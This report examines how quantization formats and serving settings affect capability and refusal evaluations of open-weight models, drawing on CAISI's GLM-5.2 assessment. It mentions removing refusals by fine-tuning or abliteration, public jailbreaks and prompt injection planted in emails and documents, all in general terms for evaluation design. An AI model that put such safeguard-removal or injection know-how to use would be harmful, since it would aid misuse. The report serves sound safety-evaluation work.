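# Choosing the serving configuration for capability and safety evaluations of open-weight models

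## What a serving configuration is

In this report, an open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what text the model produces for a given input. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai have all released open-weight models. Government institutes, researchers and developers evaluate these models to find out what they can do, including things that would be dangerous if misused, and whether they decline harmful requests.

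Evaluators run a model in one setup, but people who download it run it in many others. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on laptops and phones are usually compressed copies of the model the developer evaluated, often made by a third party with a single command. Evaluators therefore have to choose which setup to test, and readers have to judge how far the results apply to untested setups.

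### What a release leaves open

The documentation for *quantize*, a tool in llama.cpp (a free program for running models on ordinary computers), lists the files in the download of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Four large files hold the weights. Small files describe the shape of the network, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens, the units that the model reads) and some default settings for generating text. The folder also contains a license and a use policy.

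Whoever runs an open-weight model has to choose its serving configuration, which consists of the number format of the weights, the software, the prompt template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), the sampling settings (how random the choice of each token is), the context length (how much text the model can take in at once), the tools the model can call, and any safeguards around it.

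For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloaded the model's weights and ran an 8-bit version on its own cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI followed the developer's recommendations for context length, maximum output, two sampling settings, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and the amount of reasoning before an answer. Z.ai's page for the 8-bit version, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, also lists settings that vary by benchmark, such as a 10-minute limit per task in one and a million-token context in others.

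These choices can change scores substantially. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The reasoning setting can have a much larger effect. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition at its low reasoning level and 92.5% at its high one, without tools in either case. A keyword in the system prompt sets the model's reasoning level.

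### Rounding weights to 16 levels

Developers mostly release weights as 16-bit numbers, often in a format called BF16. Quantization stores them with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Four-bit quantization, for example, rounds each weight to one of 2⁴ = 16 values. In this report, a build is one copy of a model in one format, made by one tool with one recipe. The original is the developer's checkpoint from which the build derives.

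The 16 levels differ from one part of the model to another because the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale *s*. It stores each weight *w* as the whole number *q* nearest to *w*/*s*, within the range −8 to 7, and recovers an approximate weight as *s* × *q* when the model runs. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes this scheme for Q4_0, a simple llama.cpp format in which 32 weights share a scale. In an invented example with eight weights, the largest in size is −0.080, so a scale of 0.010 puts it exactly on the lowest level, −8.

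| Original weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.080 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.080 | 0.000 |
| 0.031 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.030 | −0.001 |
| 0.007 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.010 | +0.003 |
| −0.024 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.020 | +0.004 |
| 0.052 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.050 | −0.002 |
| −0.013 | −1.3 | −1 | −0.010 | +0.003 |
| 0.066 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.070 | +0.004 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.002 |

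No error here exceeds half a step, or 0.005. Kurt uses a standard approximation, that the error is spread evenly over one step. This gives a root-mean-square error of the step divided by √12, which is 0.0029 here. The root-mean-square of the eight errors in the table is 0.0027. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step, and therefore the typical error.

Because the weights in a group share a scale, one outlier can make the others less precise. If the first weight were −0.800, the scale would have to rise to 0.100. Five of the other seven weights would then round to zero, and the other two, 0.052 and 0.066, would both become 0.100. With smaller groups, an outlier affects fewer weights, but each extra scale takes up space.

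Bits per weight is the average storage per parameter, including the scales and offsets that groups of weights share. If 64 weights share a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, the overhead is 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, so a nominally 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, it uses 5.0. Kaya gives these figures for two 4-bit builds from mlx-lm, a toolkit for Apple computers.

Q4_K_M, a more elaborate 4-bit format in llama.cpp, arranges weights in blocks of 256, divides the blocks into smaller groups and compresses the scales too. It can also store some parts of a model in one type and other parts in another, which, according to Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, can cut the error considerably for a slight rise in bits per weight. Published figures for its bits per weight vary somewhat. Kurt describes it as about 4.5, but Kurt's own file is 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit one, which works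 out at 4.89. llama.cpp's documentation also reports 4.89 for Llama-3.1-8B. Kaya reports 5.00 for smaller models, which is the safer figure for planning.

The loss from this rounding can be small on ordinary benchmarks. Kurt ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five tests of mathematics, common sense, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. The 16-bit version averaged 69.47 and Q4_K_M averaged 69.15, while the smallest 3-bit build fell to 65.49. The study is a preprint about one 8-billion-parameter model, and none of the five tests measures refusal or long tasks with tools.

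### Memory and the formats in use

People quantize mainly to save memory. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by 8. Thirty billion weights therefore take 60 GB at 16 bits per weight, far more than a consumer graphics card holds. At 5 bits per weight they take 18.75 GB, which leaves 5.25 GB of a 24 GB card for working memory.

Actual builds differ from the nominal figure. Google estimates that its Gemma 4 31B model needs 69.9 GB in BF16 and 17.5 GB in Q4_0. The second number is a quarter of the first, so it apparently leaves out the scales. GotoAI lists its own 4-bit build of the model at 19.07 GB and one of Google's 4-bit builds at 23.27 GB. Both contain 14.64 GB of packed 4-bit integers. Google's build is larger because it uses smaller groups, which adds 1.37 GB of scales, and stores the model's output layer separately, which adds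 2.82 GB.

Besides the weights, the model needs working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation because the software keeps intermediate results for every token. In UVA Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, a 4-bit build of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs 17.6 GB in total at a context of 4,000 tokens and 27.4 GB at 32,000. Someone with a 24 GB card can hold a short chat with this build but cannot give it a long document. They would have to shorten the context or find a smaller build, so the card's memory limits the context length as well as the number format.

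The table lists the formats relevant to later sections. GGUF is llama.cpp's file format. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to guide rounding. AWQ first rescales the weights that most affect the values the network computes, while GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the errors it has already made. FP8 and MXFP4 store weights as low-bit floating-point numbers instead of integers. The bits-per-weight figures come from Kaya, except the lower figure for Q4_K_M, which is llama.cpp's measurement. The FP8 figure is nominal.

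| Format | Bits per weight | Who usually makes the build |
|---|---:|---|
| BF16 | 16 | The developer, as the original release |
| FP8 | about 8 | The developer, as a second release, or a hosting company |
| 8-bit integer (such as GGUF Q8_0) | 8.5 | Third parties and users |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4.9–5.0 | Third parties and users |
| AWQ | 4.5 | Third parties, sometimes the developer |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | Third parties, sometimes the developer |
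| MXFP4 | 4.25 | The developer, for models such as gpt-oss; otherwise third parties |

The last column gives the usual case, and there are exceptions. Google, for one, publishes GGUF files of its own.

### Rounding after training and during it

Most GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ builds come from post-training quantization, in which somebody rounds the model's weights after the developer has finished training it. This needs no further training, so third parties can release builds quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and a build with 4-bit weights was online within three days. According to Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8* page, anyone who had downloaded that build before 19 June needed a corrected index file, because the old one left out part of the weights. The mistake disabled a speed-up and did not affect the outputs, but it shows why the exact build, and even its date, belong in a description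 of what was tested.

In quantization-aware training, the developer continues training a model already trained at full precision while simulating low-precision weights, so that the weights reach values that keep the model accurate after rounding. As *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) explains, the rounding applies to the forward pass, in which the model computes its output, while the gradients that update the weights stay in high precision. Native low-precision training also rounds the gradients, to make training faster.

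Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that about 5,000 extra training steps, with the unrounded model's output probabilities as the target, cut the increase in perplexity from Q4_0 rounding by 54%. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a reference text.) Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announced the same kind of release for the next generation, with Q4_0 files ready for llama.cpp.

The two methods can produce files with the same label but different weights. A Q4_0 file that a volunteer rounded from the standard Gemma checkpoint has different weights from the Q4_0 file that Google produced with extra training, so test results for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Some developers also release a model in low precision from the start. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, so the 4-bit checkpoint is the original.

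### Refusal and dangerous capability

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model does not reliably decline harmful requests. Developers add this behavior in a later stage, refusal training, which rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. Kaya cites earlier findings that it acts mostly through the first few tokens of a reply and depends on a single direction in the network's internal activity. Rounding the weights can therefore disturb it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found builds of small models that refused much less although their text quality held up. Anyone with the weights can also remove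 the behavior on purpose, by further training or by an edit known as abliteration. Safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that screens requests on the developer's servers, do not come with the download.

A refusal benchmark measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. The tester sends a fixed set of them, and a person or, more often, another model judges whether each reply complies. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. CAISI's cyber benchmark has 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, which its staff posed both directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to stop a model from refusing). A good benchmark suite also includes harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly; Kaya used 250 safe prompts from XSTest. The refusal rate applies only to the kind of request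 tested. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits for software flaws without any malicious framing.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do harmful work if it tried. ExploitBench, a test CAISI ran, gives a model 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack it builds from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks. Developers compare such results with thresholds. OpenAI defines a "High" level for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capability, and reported that the default gpt-oss-120b did not reach it in any of the three. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that it refused, had poor tools or had too little time. Testers therefore try to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools,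 computing time or further training, which is called elicitation. For this reason, CAISI switched off the external safeguards of several closed models in its capability tests.

### Three candidate targets

An evaluator cannot test every configuration, so in practice it chooses among three targets. Developer precision is the number format in which the developer evaluates or serves the model. CAISI chose this target for GLM-5.2 and ran the FP8 version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. Common deployment is a build and settings that a large share of users run, perhaps a Q4_K_M file on a laptop. The worst-case configuration is the one available to users that is most capable of harm or refuses least. OpenAI targeted this when it trained gpt-oss-120b to behave as an attacker would want, on the view that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party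 could feasibly modify the model". The choice depends on whether the result is supposed to describe use by the developer, by an ordinary user, or by someone who means to do harm.

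## Matching the configuration to the claim

Someone who reads that a model "cannot write a working exploit" will probably assume this covers the copy on their own computer. Whether it does depends on which configurations the evaluator tested and what kind of claim the sentence makes. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and what they are measuring before they run anything. The guide mostly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but the advice applies to both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends that authors state the population a score describes. For an open-weight model, that population includes configurations as well as prompts.

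### Four claims

Let *C* be the set of serving configurations that the people in question can use. For each *c* in *C*, *s*(*c*) is the success rate on a dangerous task X, *r*(*c*) is the refusal rate on a fixed list of harmful requests, and *w*(*c*) is the share of use that goes through *c*. The shares add up to 1.

| Claim | Quantity | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do X" | maximum of *s*(*c*) over *C* | The most capable configuration in *C* |
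| "The model refuses", as a guarantee | minimum of *r*(*c*) over *C* | The configuration in *C* that refuses least |
| "Users meet this behavior" | sum of *w*(*c*) × *r*(*c*) over *C* | Every configuration with a sizable share of use |
| "This score reproduces" | *s*(*c*₀) or *r*(*c*₀) | One fixed configuration, *c*₀ |

The maximum is the capability ceiling. "Cannot" rarely means a success rate of exactly zero, so in practice the claim is that the ceiling is below some threshold. The minimum is the refusal floor. A guarantee that the model refuses at least 90% of a list of requests is a claim that the floor is at least 90%. In the third row, *r* could instead be the rate of any other behavior, such as giving wrong answers.

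For the questions within a test, the International Network similarly recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. The same reasoning applies across configurations. An average describes people who mostly use whatever is easy to download, but risk assessment calls for the worst case because an attacker can pick the configuration that suits them.

Reproducibility is the narrowest of the four claims. If a second laboratory runs the same build with the same settings and gets the same score, both laboratories probably ran it correctly. They have learned nothing about other builds, and perhaps little about the skill being tested. As *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of the skill it is named for.

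Adding a configuration to *C* can raise the ceiling or lower the refusal floor, but never the reverse. A well-supported claim that a model cannot do X under any configuration in a set therefore holds for every smaller set inside it, but may not hold for a larger one. For example, if no build that fits on a laptop can do X, a larger build on a rented server may still be able to.

### What one run can show

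Whatever configuration in *C* an evaluator picks, its success rate is at most the ceiling and its refusal rate is at least the floor:

*s*(*c*) ≤ maximum of *s* over *C*, and *r*(*c*) ≥ minimum of *r* over *C*.

A capability test under one configuration shows that the model's highest capability across configurations is at least the measured score. A refusal test under one configuration shows that its lowest refusal rate is at most the measured rate. A safety claim needs an upper limit on capability or a lower limit on refusal, and a single test provides neither.

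One success proves that a model has a capability, but a model can fail a test and still have the capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this argument about AI evaluations in general in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model initially exploited 5% of one type of memory flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The weights had not changed, so the 5% was a correct measurement of one configuration but a very poor estimate of the most the model could do.

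A model can pass a test without having the capability being tested. It can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, find the answer online or exploit a fault in the scoring. To guard against the last two, the International Network recommends reading transcripts and switching off internet access where the task doesn't need it. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the test task. Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another.

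Failures are also limited evidence, even about the one configuration tested. After 100 independent failures, a success rate as high as about 3% is still compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who could recognize a correct result and try 100 times at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator therefore has to say whether *s* is the success rate per attempt or the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts.

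The U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, recommended in its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that substitute tasks be at least as easy as the harmful outcome they stand for. If the model fails at something easier than the real attack, it would presumably fail at the attack too. This strengthens the inference from the test task to the real one, but not the inference from the tested configuration to the rest of *C*.

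Testing a single configuration can refute a guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests, but can't establish it. How much compliance is needed to refute the guarantee depends on its wording. A single harmful answer refutes "the model refuses every request on this list" if a person, not just a judge model, has checked the answer. Refuting "at least 90%" requires a configuration whose refusal rate is below 90% by more than sampling error. CAISI describes its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and people could also remove the refusals from the weights.

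Testing several configurations and reporting the most extreme result introduces a bias. Suppose three builds all have a true success rate of 40%, and an evaluator gives each 100 tasks. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points per build. If the errors are independent, the highest of the three scores will average about 44%, so the evaluator will tend to overstate the builds' maximum success rate. The lowest of several refusal rates will tend to be too low for the same reason. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the extreme configuration on one set of items and measuring it on another. For example, when CAISI tested whether attackers could take over GLM-5.2 through instructions planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, it picked the best attack on a development set and reported the success rate on a separate test set. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using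 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. It calls the failure to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

### An invented model with three builds

The numbers in this example are invented. A model exists in three builds, which together make up *C*. The success rates come from dangerous tasks that the model does not refuse, and the tests were large enough to make sampling error negligible.

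| Build | Task success | Refusal rate | Share of use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BF16 | 40% | 95% | 10% |
| Q4_K_M | 37% | 93% | 75% |
| Another 4-bit build | 35% | 75% | 15% |

The capability ceiling is 40%, which comes from BF16. The refusal floor is 75%, which comes from the other 4-bit build. The use-weighted refusal rate is

0.10 × 95% + 0.75 × 93% + 0.15 × 75% = 90.5%,

and no build has that rate. An evaluator who tested only BF16 would get the ceiling right but would overstate the floor by 20 points. Testing only Q4_K_M, the most popular build, would give a ceiling that is 3 points too low and a floor that is 18 points too high. No single build answers all the questions.

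The average also doesn't show how much each build contributes to the harmful answers. The overall compliance rate on harmful requests is 9.5%, and the other 4-bit build accounts for 3.75 of those percentage points. If users of all three builds send the same mix of requests, that build produces 39% of the harmful answers with 15% of the use.

The worst-case build depends on what the attacker can do, as well as on which builds are available. An attacker who only types in requests needs a build that complies and then succeeds. If compliance and success are independent, BF16 does both on 5% × 40% = 2.0% of harmful requests, Q4_K_M on 2.6% and the other 4-bit build on 8.8%, so the least capable build is the most useful to this attacker. An attacker who knows how to remove refusals would start from BF16 and get its full 40% success rate, assuming the removal doesn't damage the model.

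Suppose next that the evaluator had no results for the other 4-bit build. The two tested builds contribute 79.25 points to the average, and the untested build, with 15% of use, could add anything from 0 to 15. The use-weighted refusal rate could then be anywhere from 79.25% to 94.25%. This range is as wide as the untested share of use, so testing a few popular builds can be enough for a useful average. It can't establish the floor, because an untested build with 1% of use could still refuse nothing.

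*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) sets out a similar calculation that reweights the cases within a test to match the mix expected in deployment. The formula requires that every kind of case that occurs in deployment can also occur in the test, and that the model behaves the same way on a given kind of case in both. For builds, the equivalent requirements are that someone has tested each build in use and that a build behaves the same whoever runs it.

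The weights are a further difficulty because users react to what they find, so the system itself influences the usage data that evaluators collect. A person who meets a refusal may look for a build that refuses less, and the other 4-bit build could then receive a far larger share of *harmful requests* than its 15% share of all use. If it received 50%, with 45% going to Q4_K_M and 5% to BF16, the weighted refusal rate would be 84.1%. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) puts it, "A benchmark score is not a deployment estimand", an estimand being the quantity that a study sets out to estimate.

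### The case for developer precision

The best argument for testing at the developer's own precision is that other people can check the result. The International Network warns that a poor choice of quantization, a software bug or a wrong prompt template can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in average scores, and that the risk is greatest when evaluators run the model themselves. It advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. That comparison works best when the evaluator uses the developer's configuration. If a 4-bit build scores lower than the developer's figure, the evaluator can't tell whether the cause is rounding or a mistake. A released checkpoint also stays the same for years, while the builds people make from it appear and disappear.

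Models can be comparable without having identical settings. The International Network would keep scoring the same in every case but let prompts and generation settings vary when the aim is to measure what each model can do. Developer precision is 4-bit for gpt-oss and 16-bit for many other models. Comparing models at developer precision tests each one as its developer intended it to run, which may not be the comparison a reader has in mind.

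The main objection to testing the original build is that few people may run it. In the invented example, BF16 accounts for 10% of use. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues on these grounds that an evaluation is valid only for the build that evaluators tested. But people who care only about other builds still need the original as a reference. If a 4-bit build refuses 75% of harmful requests, nobody can tell whether quantization changed the refusal rate without knowing how often the original refuses. I think this is a good reason to test the original first, but it doesn't justify applying the original's score to builds that nobody has compared with it.

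### The case for common builds

If an evaluation asks what happens to people who use the model, the builds they use are the right ones to test. The International Network calls this external validity and recommends that tests reflect the conditions of real use as far as is practical. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary European code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, commits signatories to matching the model's expected use context, for example by giving it equivalent tools. Testing common builds can also reveal effects that a test of the original cannot detect, such as those of a faulty prompt template in a popular file.

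Popular builds change often as volunteers upload better files and popular programs switch their defaults, so a test from the spring may no longer describe what people run in the autumn. The evaluator can keep the measured refusal rate of each build and update only the shares of use that weight the average. In the invented example, if 10% of all use moved from Q4_K_M to the other 4-bit build, the average would fall by 0.10 × (93 − 75) = 1.8 points, to 88.7%. Only new builds need testing, and a new build with a small share of use can't move the average much.

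This reply works only if the evaluator has reported results for each build and has some idea of how much weight to give each one. Without download figures or other evidence of use, "the builds people commonly run" is a guess. Even with such evidence, a claim about users should carry a date.

### The case for the worst case

A developer can change or shut down a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but mostly loses that option once the weights are public. An attacker also has no reason to use an average configuration. So when deciding whether to release a model, it seems prudent to ask what it can do in the most harmful configuration an attacker could reach. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes what happens otherwise: a developer deploys a model widely without much elicitation, then someone discovers a new technique that shows the safeguards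 were insufficient all along.

Few developers seem to run tampering evaluations, in which testers alter the model before they measure it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no results from such evaluations. Without them, the paper argues, evaluators may miss harmful capabilities, and developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on standard tests.

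The worst case, however, has no natural limit. According to Google DeepMind's paper, there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. There are also many ways to alter a model. *Open Technical Problems* lists quantization, pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging with other models and several other alterations known to impair safety, and describes exhaustive testing as computationally prohibitive.

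If *C* were unlimited, the claims would be meaningless. With enough money and data, someone could overwrite every weight in the network, and the ceiling would then depend on that person's resources instead of the released model. The refusal floor would be close to zero for every open-weight model, because anyone with the skill can train refusals away. Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that they need only the set a plausible attacker could reach, and that describing that attacker is ordinary threat modeling.

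### Setting the limits of *C*

An attacker's budget, skills, and available hardware mostly determine *C*. The table shows how these limits might define *C* for three kinds of actor. The boundaries are illustrative, and an evaluator would set them for the harm in question.

| Actor | Cost and skill | Hardware | Configurations in *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | No extra spending; can download a file and copy a prompt | A laptop or one 24 GB graphics card | Published builds that fit, including published copies with refusals removed; public jailbreaks |
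| Skilled individual | Thousands of dollars; can fine-tune a model and write tools for it | Rented graphics cards | The casual user's set at any precision, plus private edits, small training runs and custom tools |
| Funded team | Millions of dollars; has machine-learning and subject experts | A cluster | The skilled individual's set, plus long training runs on specialist data |

Hardware matters most for the casual user. If the BF16 build in the invented example did not fit on a 24 GB card, the casual user's set would contain only the two 4-bit builds, and the ceiling would fall from 40% to 37%. The other two actors can rent hardware they don't own, so their limit is largely money.

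The published guidance supports this way of setting limits. Google DeepMind's paper defines elicitation as effort "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". The European code has signatories match both the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario and the expected use context, so a developer who follows it needs at least two targets. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* adds that risk assessment should cover the surrounding software and the available computing resources "as reasonably foreseeable". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, corresponds roughly to the last row of the table because it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

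Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise pessimistic about upper bounds, accept part of the reasoning. They write that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit, not everything the model could do in principle. They add that evaluators have to be *better* than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. This condition is hard to meet for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model has the advantage of access to the weights, but when the weights are open, attackers are in essentially the same position as evaluators. A government with its own specialists may be well ahead of the evaluators, and information about its abilities is classified. A claim that a particular group of attackers cannot elicit a dangerous capability is therefore more credible for amateurs than for states.

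An evaluator with fewer resources than the attacker can partly make up the difference. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and giving testers extra help where they fall short, such as more access to the model or a complex task already divided into pieces. Starting from a version of the model without refusals would also help, because the testers wouldn't have to remove them. The institute advised accounting for any remaining gap when interpreting the results.

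Because tests can underestimate capabilities, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) treats their results as lower bounds and keeps conservative safety margins. This is sensible, but the results don't show how large the margin should be. Doubling GPT-4 Turbo's measured score on the memory flaws would have allowed for 10%, but the model reached 71% with a better scaffold. A margin is more defensible when the testers have tried the methods that the attacker in question would use and further effort has stopped raising the score.

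The limits also change over time. Removing refusals from a model takes some skill, but downloading a copy with the refusals already removed takes almost none. Once someone publishes such a copy, casual users can run it if it fits on their hardware. The same goes for a new jailbreak or a better scaffold. An evaluator who wants to claim that casual users cannot get a certain kind of help from a model has to include what others are likely to publish, or else limit the claim to what was available on the day of the test.

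## Testing at the precision the developer serves

An appendix to CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 describes the setup closely enough for another laboratory to copy most of it.

### CAISI's setup for GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 processors. It sent no requests to Z.ai's API or to other companies that host the model. CAISI warns that tests through those services may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A host can filter requests or switch to another build without telling anyone.

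CAISI next had to pick a number format. Z.ai's *GLM-5* page lists GLM-5.2 in BF16 and offers FP8 as a separate download. CAISI's evidence that Z.ai serves FP8 to its own users was a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to hosting companies. Such a listing is indirect evidence and can change at any time, so asking the developer would be better. An evaluator who relies on a listing should record the date they checked it.

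CAISI then applied Z.ai's recommended settings, one of which keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation from turn to turn. Developers' instructions on this differ. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss to remove the reasoning from past turns, while Moonshot AI requires users of its Kimi K3 model to pass it back unchanged. An evaluator who used one rule for every model would misconfigure some of them.

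Finally, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition for high-school students). CAISI says it did this to rule out errors in the setup and to verify that quantization does not significantly degrade performance. The check is much better suited to finding setup errors than to verifying the effect of quantization.

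### What a matching score can detect

CAISI measured 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond with a standard error of 2.0 points, and Z.ai had reported 91.2%. Z.ai gives no standard error, but a similar score on the same number of questions implies about 2.0 points as well. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2.0² + 2.0²) = 2.8 points,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 × 2.8, or about 5.5 points. A smaller drop could therefore pass unnoticed. Even a true drop of 5.5 points would cross that line only about half the time, and the drop would have to be about 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. A fall from 91.2% to 85.7% means 11 more wrong answers out of 198, which raises the error rate from 8.8% to 14.3%.

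Assuming independence probably makes the margin of error too wide, because both laboratories used the same questions and so share some of the error. Calculating how much narrower it should be would require each laboratory's answers to each question, or repeated runs. With independent samples and the same accuracy, each laboratory would need about 1,500 questions to reduce the margin to 2 points.

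Vendors of quantized builds face the same problem. *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* compares VESSL AI's 4-bit build of Kimi K3 with Moonshot's published scores and finds that all four scores are within two standard errors of the originals. On a test with 100 questions, two standard errors came to 7.7 points, so the build passed even though it scored 7.3 points above the original. VESSL AI warns against reading this as an improvement. On GPQA-Diamond, the build scored 92.9% against Moonshot's 93.5%, and two standard errors came to 3.6 points. That margin includes only the sampling error in VESSL AI's score. Adding a similar error for Moonshot's score would widen it to about 5.1 points.

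*GLM 5.2 FP8* gives the 91.2% without naming the format that Z.ai scored, so even a larger sample would not show whether FP8 rounding lowered GLM-5.2's score. If Z.ai scored the BF16 version, the match is weak evidence that rounding to FP8 does little harm, but if it scored the FP8 version, the match shows only that CAISI ran the same version correctly. To measure the effect of rounding, CAISI would have had to run both versions itself.

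The AIME 2026 comparison is less informative. Z.ai reports 99.2%, and CAISI does not publish its own score or the difference it would have accepted. A model that solves nearly every AIME problem may lose some ability on harder problems without missing any more of the AIME ones.

Large mistakes are easier to detect. For AIME 2026, Z.ai used the same answer-format prompt that strongly affected CAISI's other mathematics scores, so a missing prompt would probably have shown up in the AIME score. A broken build is even easier to spot. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that a quantization method called SmoothQuant caused Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct to give invalid replies to 99.8% of the prompts in one test, a failure that any benchmark would have revealed.

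A match on GPQA also may not extend to tests in which the model uses tools over many steps. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI's model card for a 2025 release, reports 84.5% on GPQA, and CAISI measured 83.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, Moonshot reports 71.3% and CAISI 56.2%. CAISI has since said that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Tests of dangerous cyber capability are more like SWE-bench than GPQA. If quantization made a model worse at long tasks, setup differences that change scores this much could easily hide the effect.

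### No refusal score to match

GPQA and AIME contain no harmful requests, so reproducing scores on them gives no information about refusal. Kadadekar found that quantized builds can refuse much less often while their quality scores remain similar, so similar quality scores are not enough to infer similar refusal rates. CAISI could not have run an equivalent check on refusals, because Z.ai had published no safeguard results to reproduce.

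The study that found the SmoothQuant failure also provides a little direct evidence on 8-bit weights. Gemma-7B-Instruct gave safe replies to 92.9% of the study's harmful English prompts at full precision and 92.4% in FP8. The standard deviations were 1.5 and 2.2 points, so the difference is well within the noise. This is mildly reassuring, but Gemma-7B is an old model with about a hundredth of GLM-5.2's parameters.

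An evaluator would have to send the same harmful requests to the BF16 and FP8 versions of GLM-5.2 to find out whether FP8 had changed its refusals. This would take much less time on the larger servers than repeating the agent tests in BF16, because single-turn requests are short.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

CAISI (2026) used nearly the same procedure for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It again ran the model on cloud-based processors with the developer's recommended settings, but reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score. This time it gave one reason for the check, to rule out setup errors, and did not name the number format. DeepSeek's own release stores its largest group of weights in a 4-bit format, so CAISI probably ran that.

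Reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score confirmed that CAISI was running V4 Pro properly, but not that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks was representative. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months older. On CAISI's benchmarks, two of which were non-public, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both sets of results can be correct, because the gap between models varies by benchmark. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites programs in another language.

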